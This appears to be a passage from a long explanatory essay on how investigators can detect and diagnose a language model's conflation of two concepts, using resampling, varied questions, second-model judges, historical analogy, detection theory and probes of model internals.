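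The post also objects that doubling the scores makes them look worse. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, since a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models misclassified more than half of the examples. But the post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples. The paper describes doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, and guessing would not produce a correct haiku that often. The 40 percent rates for those two tasks should probably stand.

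Mancoridis and colleagues recognized that one definition might be considered a weak test of understanding, so they also tried requiring a model to classify up to four examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. The share of cases in which the model then got ten further questions right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call the improvement modest, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model with a 91 percent chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 40 percent of the time. The result shows that a correct definition and four correct applications don't guarantee ten more, which is a weaker claim than that the model doesn't understand the concept.

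### A case where the two concepts part

Neither definitions nor examples force a model to choose between two concepts. For that, the investigator needs a case in which they give different answers. In the clinic, changing the infection rate does this:

| | 1% of patients infected | A third of patients infected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infected patients who test positive | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 15% | 90% |

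A model that answers 90 percent in all four cells is treating the second quantity as the first. The doctor can see this without calculating the 15 percent. A positive result is less likely to indicate infection when the infection is rare, so the answer should change with how common the infection is.

The wording of the question matters as much as the numbers. Naming both quantities may prompt the model to draw a distinction it would otherwise have missed, much as Okumura's mention of causal relationships restored caution about causation. The doctor should therefore also ask, in a separate session and without naming either quantity, what a patient with a positive result should do. If the model correctly answers the question that names both quantities but bases its advice on 90 percent, it can draw the distinction but didn't apply it when giving advice.

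Accuracy can differ greatly between the two kinds of question. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character in a story knows or believes with applied questions, which require using that information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model answered 99.4 percent of the first kind correctly but only 27.5 percent of the applied questions, so the first kind alone would not have revealed the failure. Every model had a gap of at least 21 percentage points on that benchmark. On another, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the applied questions. A gap on one set of questions is therefore poor evidence of a gap on another.

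Failure on an applied question is also hard to interpret if the question is difficult for other reasons. *KLEAR* (2026) tested this with Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasing amounts of application. For three Korean models, the share of failures due to missing knowledge fell from 42 to 14 percent as the questions became more demanding, while the share due to poor application rose from 37 to 77 percent. Eight models still made many errors on the most demanding questions when given the knowledge they needed. Adding statements about how to apply that knowledge raised accuracy by another 3 to 15 points.

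The case where the concepts give different answers should therefore be as easy as possible in every other respect. The clinic table needs only a little arithmetic. A wrong answer to a six-variable puzzle about causes, by contrast, would be very weak evidence of whether the model could tell a cause from a correlation.

### Which conflations each procedure can expose

Resampling is best at finding careless wording. If one answer conflates two quantities and the other nine keep them apart, the exception is easy to spot. Resampling is much worse at finding mistakes that the prompt encourages. In Okumura's study, repeated replies to the requests for business advice without data almost never included doubts about causation, so resampling would have shown almost no disagreement on that point.

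| What lies behind the merged text | Asking the same question ten times | Varied questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Careless wording | Usually exposes it | Usually exposes it |
| A distinction that the model can draw but didn't apply | Often misses it | Exposes it if one question names the distinction and another doesn't |
| A local definition that the model hasn't seen | Missed at least 41% of errors in Wu and Xiao's test | Misses it unless the investigator supplies the source's definition |
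| A missing distinction | Misses it if the model merges the concepts the same way each time | Needs a case where the concepts part |

Varied questioning is a stronger procedure than resampling, but the investigator has to suspect that the model conflates a particular pair of concepts before writing the questions. A doctor who has never noticed that the clinic's two quantities differ won't think of changing the infection rate. Resampling doesn't require such a suspicion, so a program can run it on every answer.

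A model that passes both checks may still lack the distinction. For example, many statistics textbooks include the problem of the rare infection and the fairly accurate test, so a model could reproduce the standard solution but be unable to handle the same two quantities in a report on fraud alerts or airport security. The investigator can reduce this risk by inventing new settings and numbers.

A few correct answers are weak evidence against a conflation. If a model gets ten randomly chosen cases right, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence bound). Getting that bound below 1 percent would take about 300 cases without a mistake, and the bound would apply only to the kinds of cases the investigator thought to include.

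## Would a second model catch the conflation?

A doctor who doesn't know which two concepts to ask about can still show the clinic passage to another company's chatbot and ask whether the reasoning holds. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. A judge costs little and can check a text of unknown origin.

A different model is also a stricter checker than the model that wrote the text. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Checkers from another model family (a group of related models) improved results more than checkers from the same family, and the benefit shrank as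 the checker's answers became more similar to those of the model it checked.

The benefit of a second model depends on the two models making different mistakes. Suppose each misjudges 10 percent of passages. If their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge only 1 percent. If they always fail on the same passages, the second model will catch none of the first one's mistakes.

This assumption is especially doubtful for conflation. Two models are unlikely to invent the same date, but they have learned from much the same writing, in which people use "significant" to mean "large" and "autonomy" to mean "agency". Both models in Wu and Xiao's test had the most trouble with familiar words that had new meanings. Models plausibly pick up the same conflations from the same texts, but a shared source of errors does not show how often those errors coincide.

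### How often models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap for multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
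|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Faulty questions may explain some of this. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, and better models will do this more often. But Kim and colleagues also found that when a model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

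### Ten judges with the information of 3.5

A panel of several judges may not solve the problem, because their errors can be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges from five small open models, each with two prompts. The judges picked the better of two responses for 1,133 pairs with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together.

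The researchers converted this into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For this panel, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. The average error rate of the ten judges is as uncertain as that of 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 4.9. The formula doesn't measure how often the majority is right, and Hossain and colleagues warn that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the ten.

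Other panels had higher correlations:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row were right about 92 percent of the time, and because they made so few errors, their correlation is sensitive to bad labels. If 1 in 20 pairs had the wrong label and all three models answered those pairs correctly, the correlation could be about 0.6 even if their real mistakes were unrelated. The figure of 0.56 may therefore overstate how often these models share real mistakes.

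*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to conflation. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but the panel still had only 2.7 effective judges on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed.

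A panel does not always beat its best member. Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one dataset and was 6.5 points behind on another. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, the panel did better than each individual judge despite the high correlation.

A model can be confident in an error, and other models may repeat it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the errors that Jev, the model that reports a confidence score, made most confidently. Three language models from other companies repeated Jev's answer in 96 percent of their verdicts on those cases, compared with the 50 percent expected if errors were independent. On criteria with a graded scale, the judges also agreed with each other more than with people. This may be partly because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models.

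### Where a second model does help

Other studies found that a second model catches errors that repeated questioning misses. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers each from the model under test and a second model. It scored how much the first model's answers disagreed with each other and with the second model's, then took a weighted average of the two scores.

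On factual questions, this average separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's answers alone. A weaker second model also helped if its answers didn't count for too much. A weaker model can help as long as it fails on different questions from the first, even if it fails on more of them.

Xue and colleagues also designed a cheaper version that consults the second model only when the first model's answers partly disagree. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, this version at its best setting raised AUROC by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 over using only the first model's answers, depending on the set of questions. It saves money when checking for ordinary factual errors but is a poor choice for detecting conflations, because if the first model copies the clinic's 90 percent into all ten answers, the program will accept them without consulting the second model.

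A second model has most to add when the first model's errors are stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement between samples, had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. The Llama model is much larger, so it may simply have known more of the answers. The figure also excludes questions where it made the same error only some of the time.

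A second model can also check an answer without generating text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable each token of the first model's answer was under a second model. On exam-style questions, this measure separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Models of similar size from different families worked well. The method requires the second model's token probabilities, which a reader can get by running an open model. It may be less suited to detecting conflation, because a model trained on many examples of a common conflation is unlikely to assign its usual wording a low probability.

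### Agreement and disagreement

These results are compatible with the panel studies, because two models can be far from independent and still do better than one. The panel studies compare real judges with perfectly independent ones, while Xue and colleagues compare two models with one.

Suppose that two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong. If p is the error rate, both will be wrong on a share of p² + ρp(1 − p):

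| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| First model's errors that the second exposes | 90 | 40 |
| Questions where they agree | 820 | 920 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Even with the higher correlation, the second model exposes 40 of the first model's 100 errors. The first model is wrong in half of the disagreements, compared with a tenth of all questions, so a disagreement is worth investigating. Agreement is much less informative, because it lowers the chance of an error only from 10 to 6.5 percent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends treating the two outcomes this way. It reports a faulty translation that had passed earlier checks and was discovered when a second model, tried to save money, disagreed with the first.

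The overlap figures of 60 and 9.6 percent are compatible too. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted every question on which one model made a stable error. If a second model got 16 of 100 such questions wrong and matched the first model's wrong answer on 60 percent of those, it would share about 10 of the 100 errors.

A second model has a good chance of catching a conflation that is peculiar to the model that wrote the text. If nearly every model treats the two terms as synonyms, the correlation for that mistake is close to 1, and unanimous agreement among a panel of models is almost no evidence that the usage is correct. The doctor can't work out from an average over thousands of general questions which of these situations applies to the clinic passage.

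### The nearest test is about spin

None of these studies measured conflation. Their questions were about general knowledge, exam subjects, the quality of responses, and whether one sentence follows from another. An error that models share on these questions could be a missing fact or an arithmetic slip, so the correlation between models' errors could be higher or lower for conflation.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) comes closer by studying spin in medical abstracts, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The models were good at detecting spin when asked to look for it, but it influenced their ratings of a treatment's benefit more than it influenced those of human experts. A second model might therefore recognise an exaggerated claim and still repeat it if the doctor asks only whether the treatment works.

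### What to give the judge

A second model is much more likely to catch a mismatch with the source text when it can see that text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, describes an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge model that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range, it flagged the answer.

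The researchers tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, where 0.5 is chance. Without the source, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so paying more for a judge didn't make up for a missing source. In another test, the most relevant 11 percent of the source was enough to keep 98 percent of the recall. Most of the paper's numerical predictions failed, but the gap between scores with and without the source is large and appeared with all three judges.

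The source won't help if it contains the same conflation. The judge then also needs an explicit definition of both concepts. For the clinic passage, the doctor could write:

> Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive. Predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who are infected. Which of these is the 90 percent, and which does the conclusion depend on?

This does the hardest part of the substitution test for the judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both models and people had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented claim, and a conflation usually hides a premise. Explicit criteria may also reduce false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues told a judge the requirements an answer had to meet, it made 3.6 fewer false complaints per sound answer.

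Giving the second model a definition doesn't guarantee that it will catch the conflation, as the codebook experiments showed. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models acting as judges often failed to follow a supplied answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The researchers had deliberately swapped in wrong answers, so the judges may have been right not to follow them. But a judge could also fail to apply a contract's unusual definition of "Trademarks" because it conflicts with the ordinary meaning.

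Experts can label a small set of passages to check whether the judge applies the definitions. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate their judges' shared errors. For conflation, the set should include sound passages that use the same vocabulary as the faulty ones, and cases where the two concepts lead to different answers. If two judges miss the same passages in this set, their agreement on new ones deserves little weight.

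A test set of 100 passages gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 50 passages that contain the conflation and 5 of 50 sound ones. The 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate is about 4 to 21 percent. If 5 percent of real passages contain the conflation and the judge catches 80 percent of them, then anywhere from 16 to 49 percent of its flags could be correct, depending on where in that interval the false-alarm rate falls. Any further labelling should therefore focus on sound passages, which are also the easiest to collect.

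## What can outputs not settle, and do the model's internals settle it?

A second model with the right definitions may show that the clinic passage conflates two quantities, but not why. The model that wrote the passage may have worded it carelessly, failed to apply a distinction it can draw, or lacked the distinction altogether. The remedy depends on the cause. Proofreading is enough for careless wording, and a prompt that names both quantities may fix an unapplied distinction, but neither will help a model that can't tell the quantities apart.

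### The argument from a single passage

The case against diagnosing a model from one text has three premises:

1. Each of the three states can produce the clinic passage word for word.
2. A reader who has only the passage has no evidence about the model except its wording.
3. Wording that all three states can produce doesn't rule any of them out.

It follows that the reader can't tell which state the model was in.

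The first premise is safe to assume for a passage of a few sentences, but not for a long text. If a 20-page report keeps the two quantities apart on 19 pages and conflates them on one, its writer can almost certainly distinguish them. If the report conflates them on every page, careless wording is an unlikely explanation, though the writer could still be able to distinguish them and never have done so in the report.

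The second premise leaves out what the reader knows about models in general. Suppose that careless models merge the quantities in 5 percent of such passages, models that often fail to apply the distinction do so in 50 percent, and models that lack it always do. Here is how one merged passage would change the chance of each state, from two different starting points:

| State | Even start: before | After | Uneven start: before | After |
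|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless wording | 33% | 3% | 70% | 17% |
| Unapplied distinction | 33% | 32% | 25% | 60% |
| Missing distinction | 33% | 65% | 5% | 24% |

So the passage is evidence after all, and in both cases it makes a missing distinction more likely. But the most likely explanation depends on how common each state was to begin with, which can't be learned from the passage. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that one short text can shift the odds between the three states but is rarely enough to identify the right one.

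### What more questions can settle

Further questions can often settle it, as the clinic table with two infection rates showed, but they are better at showing that a model has a distinction than that it lacks one. A model that lacked the distinction would fail under every wording, so a few clear successes that it couldn't have memorised are enough to show that it has the distinction. No number of failures proves that the distinction is missing, because the model might succeed under the next wording. An investigator who had stopped Nguyen and Salim's experiment before trying the instruction that forbade fact-checking would have thought the models much more confused than they were.

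Philosophers disagree about whether anything would be left to find out about a model once it had answered every possible question. Suppose two models answer every question identically, but one works out its answers while the other looks them up in an enormous stored list. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine like the second to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His opponents reply that if no question could distinguish the two models, it is meaningless to say that only one of them understands.

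For conflation, much of this dispute is about definitions. If lacking a distinction means failing under every wording, then two models that give the same answers either both have the distinction or both lack it. Someone who thinks the model that reads its answers from a list still lacks the distinction is using a stricter definition, which also considers how a model produces its answers.

The process would make a practical difference if somebody changed the models. A developer might fix thousands of the first model's answers by correcting one rule, but would have to replace each entry in the second model's list. A user who leaves both models unchanged has no reason to prefer either. Real investigators can't ask every question, so the process matters to them mainly as evidence about the answers they haven't seen.

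### When heat and temperature were one concept

Historians can't question the authors they study, but they sometimes argue that an author lacked a distinction. The psychologist Susan Carey and her colleague Wiser made this argument in 1983 about the Experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento, a group of seventeenth-century scientists in Florence. Carey (1988) summarises their case in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*.

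Heat and temperature are different kinds of quantity. Amounts of heat add up, so two identical cups of hot water hold twice as much heat as one. Temperatures don't add up, so mixing a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F gives water at 90°F, not 180°F. *Heat* (Fenby, 1987) dates the clear distinction between the two to the mid-eighteenth century and associates it mainly with the chemist Joseph Black.

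The Experimenters published their work in 1667, long before Black. *Entropy and the Experience of Heat* describes how they filled a glass bulb with liquid, placed the bulb in a mixture of ice and salt, and watched the liquid's level in its long, thin neck. They timed the changes with a pendulum because they thought of cold as a force and wanted to know how large its effect was and how fast it acted.

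If such writings use one term where we would use two, Carey sees three possible explanations. The writers might have had a single concept that fused heat and temperature, or they might have had only one of the two concepts. Or they might have had both but believed that the two quantities always rise and fall together, and so used one as a rough substitute for the other. The third possibility applies to models too. A model could encode the different definitions of the clinic's two quantities and still treat them as interchangeable because it also encodes an assumption that their values are always about the same.

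Carey argues that only the role of a concept in the authors' whole theory can separate these explanations. She and Wiser relied on four features of the Experimenters' work:

- Their "heat" had both a strength, which caused effects, and an intensity. We would assign the first to heat and the second to temperature.
- They never measured the two separately.
- Unlike Black, they didn't investigate how the two were related.
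- They linked mechanical effects to a single variable, "degree of heat", which in some contexts must mean temperature and in others the amount of heat.

The first and last features count against the idea that the Experimenters simply lacked one of the concepts, since they used their term for both. The other two count against a false belief that the quantities always go together, because someone who held that belief could state the relationship, and perhaps test it. This second argument is weaker because it depends on what the Experimenters didn't do, and people often leave an assumption unstated because it seems obvious.

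Carey also borrows an argument about translation from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The chemist Joseph Priestley called several substances "dephlogisticated". A modern translator can write "oxygen" in one place and "oxygen enriched" in another, and each sentence will refer to the right thing. But Kuhn calls the resulting text disjointed, because Priestley's reasoning depended on these substances having something in common.

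The substitution test has the same effect on the clinic passage. A result from one passage shows only that the argument depends on the merged idea. It becomes evidence about the writer when arguments throughout the writer's work fail in the same way.

### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was not satisfied and wrote to Carey (McCarthy, 1983) that anyone who mixes different amounts of hot and cold water has to distinguish a quantity that adds up from one that doesn't. A litre of water at 80°C mixed with a litre at 20°C ends up at 50°C, but mixed with only a tenth of a litre at 20°C, it ends up at about 75°C. We know from common sense that a little cold water hardly cools a lot of hot water. He asked, "How then did they manage to remain confused?"

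One possible answer is that a person can know this about water without having a theory that explains it, just as a cook knows it and needn't have any concept of the amount of heat. But the objection does show that the most valuable evidence would be a case where the two quantities vary separately and the authors had to say what would happen. Black's discovery of latent heat is another such case. Melting ice absorbs heat while its temperature stays the same, which makes no sense to someone who treats heat and temperature as the same quantity.

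McCarthy's interest in the Experimenters was practical. He believed that all concepts outside mathematics are confused to some extent, so intelligent programs would have to work with confused concepts and correct them when they detected a problem. On this view, missing distinctions are normal, and what matters is how much a person or program can do with a confused concept before it causes errors.

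Carey's case shows that texts alone can support a claim that their authors lacked a distinction. But this took a large body of work, close attention to what the authors measured, and readers who had both concepts.

The first is that a model can copy the distinction from textbooks, which the Experimenters could not do. So its correct use of both words is much weaker evidence than the same usage would have been in 1667.

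The second is that an investigator can give a model new tasks. Carey and Wiser counted it as evidence of conflation that the Experimenters never measured heat and temperature separately. An investigator could ask a model to plan a study of the clinic's test, without naming either quantity, and see whether the plan includes counting both how many infected people test positive and how many positive results are correct. If, across many kinds of test, the model planned to collect only the first figure and then used it as if it were the second, that would resemble the evidence from Florence.

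### Can a detector learn from correct examples?

A program that learned to recognise conflation might do this reading faster than a historian. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about a similar task, learning to recognise false statements from examples. Their setting works like a game:

1. An adversary chooses a set K, which contains all the true statements. K is one of a list of candidate sets, each representing a way the world might be. The detector knows the list but not the choice.
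2. The adversary also chooses a set G, which contains everything the language model might output. The model hallucinates if G includes anything outside K.
3. The detector sees the true statements one at a time, in any order and perhaps with repeats, but so that each one appears eventually.
4. After each statement, the detector can check whether particular statements are in G. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates.

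The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. It doesn't have to identify that point, and it has unlimited time and computing power.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can always succeed exactly when it could also identify which candidate is K from the same examples. In learning theory, this second task is called language identification in the limit, and Dana Angluin had already shown that few collections of candidates allow it.

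A small case shows why correct examples may not be enough. Suppose the statements are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can output all of them. Either every number is true, or only the numbers up to some limit are. The adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. If this went on forever, 1 would be the only true statement and the model would be hallucinating, so a winning detector must eventually report hallucination. When it does, the adversary shows it 2 until it reports hallucination again, then moves on to 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so every number is true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has reported hallucination infinitely many times. A detector that never reports hallucination loses whenever there is a limit.

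The paper's own illustration appears to be wrong. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But a detector could take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If K is the even numbers, this divisor stays at 2 once the number 2 has appeared. The detector can then check the model's possible outputs one by one for odd numbers. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows that correct examples are sometimes enough, depending on which candidates the detector has to consider.

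### Why labelled errors help

In the second version of the game, the adversary shows the detector every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can then always win with a very simple strategy. It answers "no hallucination" until it is shown a statement in G labeled "false", and answers "hallucination" from then on. If the model can output a false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label.

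This also shows how limited the positive result is. The detector never has to generalise from labelled errors to new ones, because it can wait until somebody labels the new ones. The theorem gives no estimate of how many labels a useful detector would need.

The mathematics does not depend on what the statements are about, so it carries over to conflation if we replace true statements with sound passages and hallucinations with merged texts. The replacement assumes that every passage is definitely one or the other, which is doubtful for a word like "agency". Several other features of the game make it a poor guide to practical detectors:

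- The question is whether the model ever produces a faulty passage. For any current model the answer is surely yes, and a reader wants to know about one passage in particular.
- The detector has to be right in every possible case. A detector that misses one conflation in five may still be useful.
- The detector gets no definitions or sources. Someone who knows that the true numbers stop at 500 doesn't need any examples.

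Karbasi and colleagues take their negative result as a strong sign that detection is even harder in practice, since real statements can be ambiguous and real training data contains mistakes. But real detectors also have help that the game leaves out. The substitution test, for example, starts from definitions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem does support one practical recommendation, which is to include conflations that an expert has labelled in a program's training examples. A program trained only on sound passages about medical tests cannot distinguish an unfamiliar conflation from an unfamiliar kind of sound passage.

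### Valid arguments with false conclusions

If a model's outputs don't show why it conflates two concepts, researchers with access to its internals can look for the distinction there. The most detailed attempt to do this for a pair of concepts is *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025). An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, even if the premises are in fact false. In the paper, a conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world.

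They tested the difference with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. The table gives one of their examples of each kind, with the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-32B on all test items of that kind:

| Example | Valid? | Plausible? | Correct, answering at once | Correct, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98.7% |
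| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | Yes | No | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | No | Yes | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | No | No | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model had to answer at once, it made few mistakes if validity and plausibility pointed to the same answer, and many if they didn't. For valid arguments, its accuracy was 100% when the two agreed and 60.9% when they didn't, a gap of 39.1 points. For invalid arguments, it was 98.0% and 67.5%, a gap of 30.5 points. The content effect is the average of these two gaps, about 0.35 on a scale where 0 means plausibility makes no difference and 1 means it decides every answer.

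All ten models in the study, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, showed the effect when they answered immediately, with values from 0.06 to 0.42. When they reasoned step by step first, the values fell to between −0.01 and 0.15. Psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people make the same mistake.

Much of the diagnosis can be made from these outputs. The prompt explained what "valid" meant in both conditions, and when the models had room to reason, each averaged at least 89 percent accuracy across the four kinds of argument. So the models could draw the distinction fairly well, but often failed to apply it when they had to answer in one word.

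### Two similar directions

To see how the models represented the two concepts, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded their activations just before they gave an answer. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations at each layer form a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the points for all the arguments that a model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

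v(validity) = mean activations for "valid" − mean activations for "invalid"

The result is a direction in that space. They found a plausibility direction the same way, by asking the models whether single statements were true or false.

They then compared the validity and plausibility directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the two models they examined most closely, the similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 to 60 degrees. The similarity between validity and two unrelated distinctions, harmful or harmless requests and broader or narrower categories, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Validity and plausibility were therefore unusually close but far from identical.

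The researchers used steering to test whether the directions affected the answers. While a model was judging whether an argument was valid, they added the plausibility direction to its activations, or subtracted it if the model had been about to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers. Steering with the validity direction also changed judgements about truth.

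The researchers also tried to separate the concepts. They subtracted the model's average activations during the plausibility task from its average activations during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect, which measures bias, fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy hardly changed, rising from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. For Qwen3-14B, they report that accuracy rose from 86.54 to 96.70 percent. The second figure is identical to the one they give for the same model with step-by-step reasoning, so it may be a copying error.

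### How much the directions explain

The steering results are strong evidence that the two directions influence the answers, but there are at least two reasons to doubt that the results show a merged concept.

One possible explanation for the overlap between the validity and truth directions is that "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. The researchers took the activations just before the answer, and steering worked only in the later layers, where a model is close to choosing its next word. The shared part of the two directions could therefore represent something like "answer favourably" rather than a mixture of logic and fact. The two comparison concepts don't rule out this explanation, since calling a category broader or a request harmless doesn't endorse a claim as correct. A task such as judging whether a sum is correct would be a better comparison.

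The researchers also sorted the arguments by the models' own answers instead of the correct ones, because they wanted to capture what the models "believed". But a biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. The published accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that 67 percent of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those it called invalid. Sorting by the correct answers would have made the shares 46 percent for valid arguments and 54 percent for invalid ones. With the model's answers, the difference between the two groups' averages would include some plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately.

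This second problem can't explain the whole similarity. When the models reasoned first, their answers depended much less on plausibility, yet the two directions remained about as close. That finding is also a difficulty for the researchers' explanation that similar directions cause the conflation, because the conflation nearly disappeared while the directions stayed similar.

Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was larger when the directions for validity and plausibility were more similar. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the effect (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.10). Requiring the model to answer at once added 0.19 to the effect. So for these models, how the question is asked predicts confusion of validity with plausibility better than the similarity of the directions does.

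Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the moment before the answer, and suggest studying how the representations develop while a model reasons. They guess that the directions are similar because most valid arguments in the training data have true premises, so models rarely see a valid argument for a false conclusion.

### Detectors that read internals

A direction can also serve as a detector. A program measures where a new text's activations lie along it and flags the text if they fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Karbasi and colleagues cite an early example by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's activations for sentences that people had marked as true or false. The classifier did significantly better than methods based on token probabilities.

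Such detectors often fail on data unlike their training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that several, including Azaria and Mitchell's, didn't generalise to negated sentences. A detector that had found the model's own representation of truth should have worked on those sentences too. Orgad and colleagues found in 2024 that detectors trained on one dataset generalised poorly to others that called for different skills.

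The likely reason is that training rewards any feature that separates the examples, intended or not, as it did with Jin and colleagues' causal puzzles. Bertolazzi and colleagues built all their syllogisms from ten sets of three related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and used the same sets for training and testing, so their results don't show whether the validity direction would work on a legal argument or a medical report. A detector trained on activations from passages about medical tests might likewise miss the same conflation in a report on fraud alerts.

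Using a model's internals to detect conflation still requires someone to judge outputs. Activations come without labels, so someone has to decide which texts conflate concepts before a program can learn to recognise them. Where experts disagree, as they do about agency, the detector will learn the labeller's opinion.

Access to internals could still help developers choose which questions to ask. A developer could measure the similarity between the model's internal representations of hundreds of pairs of concepts, pick the most similar pairs, and write cases where one concept applies and the other doesn't. If the model failed more often on those pairs than on others, the developer would have found conflations that nobody had suspected. Most outside users can't measure this similarity because they don't have the weights.
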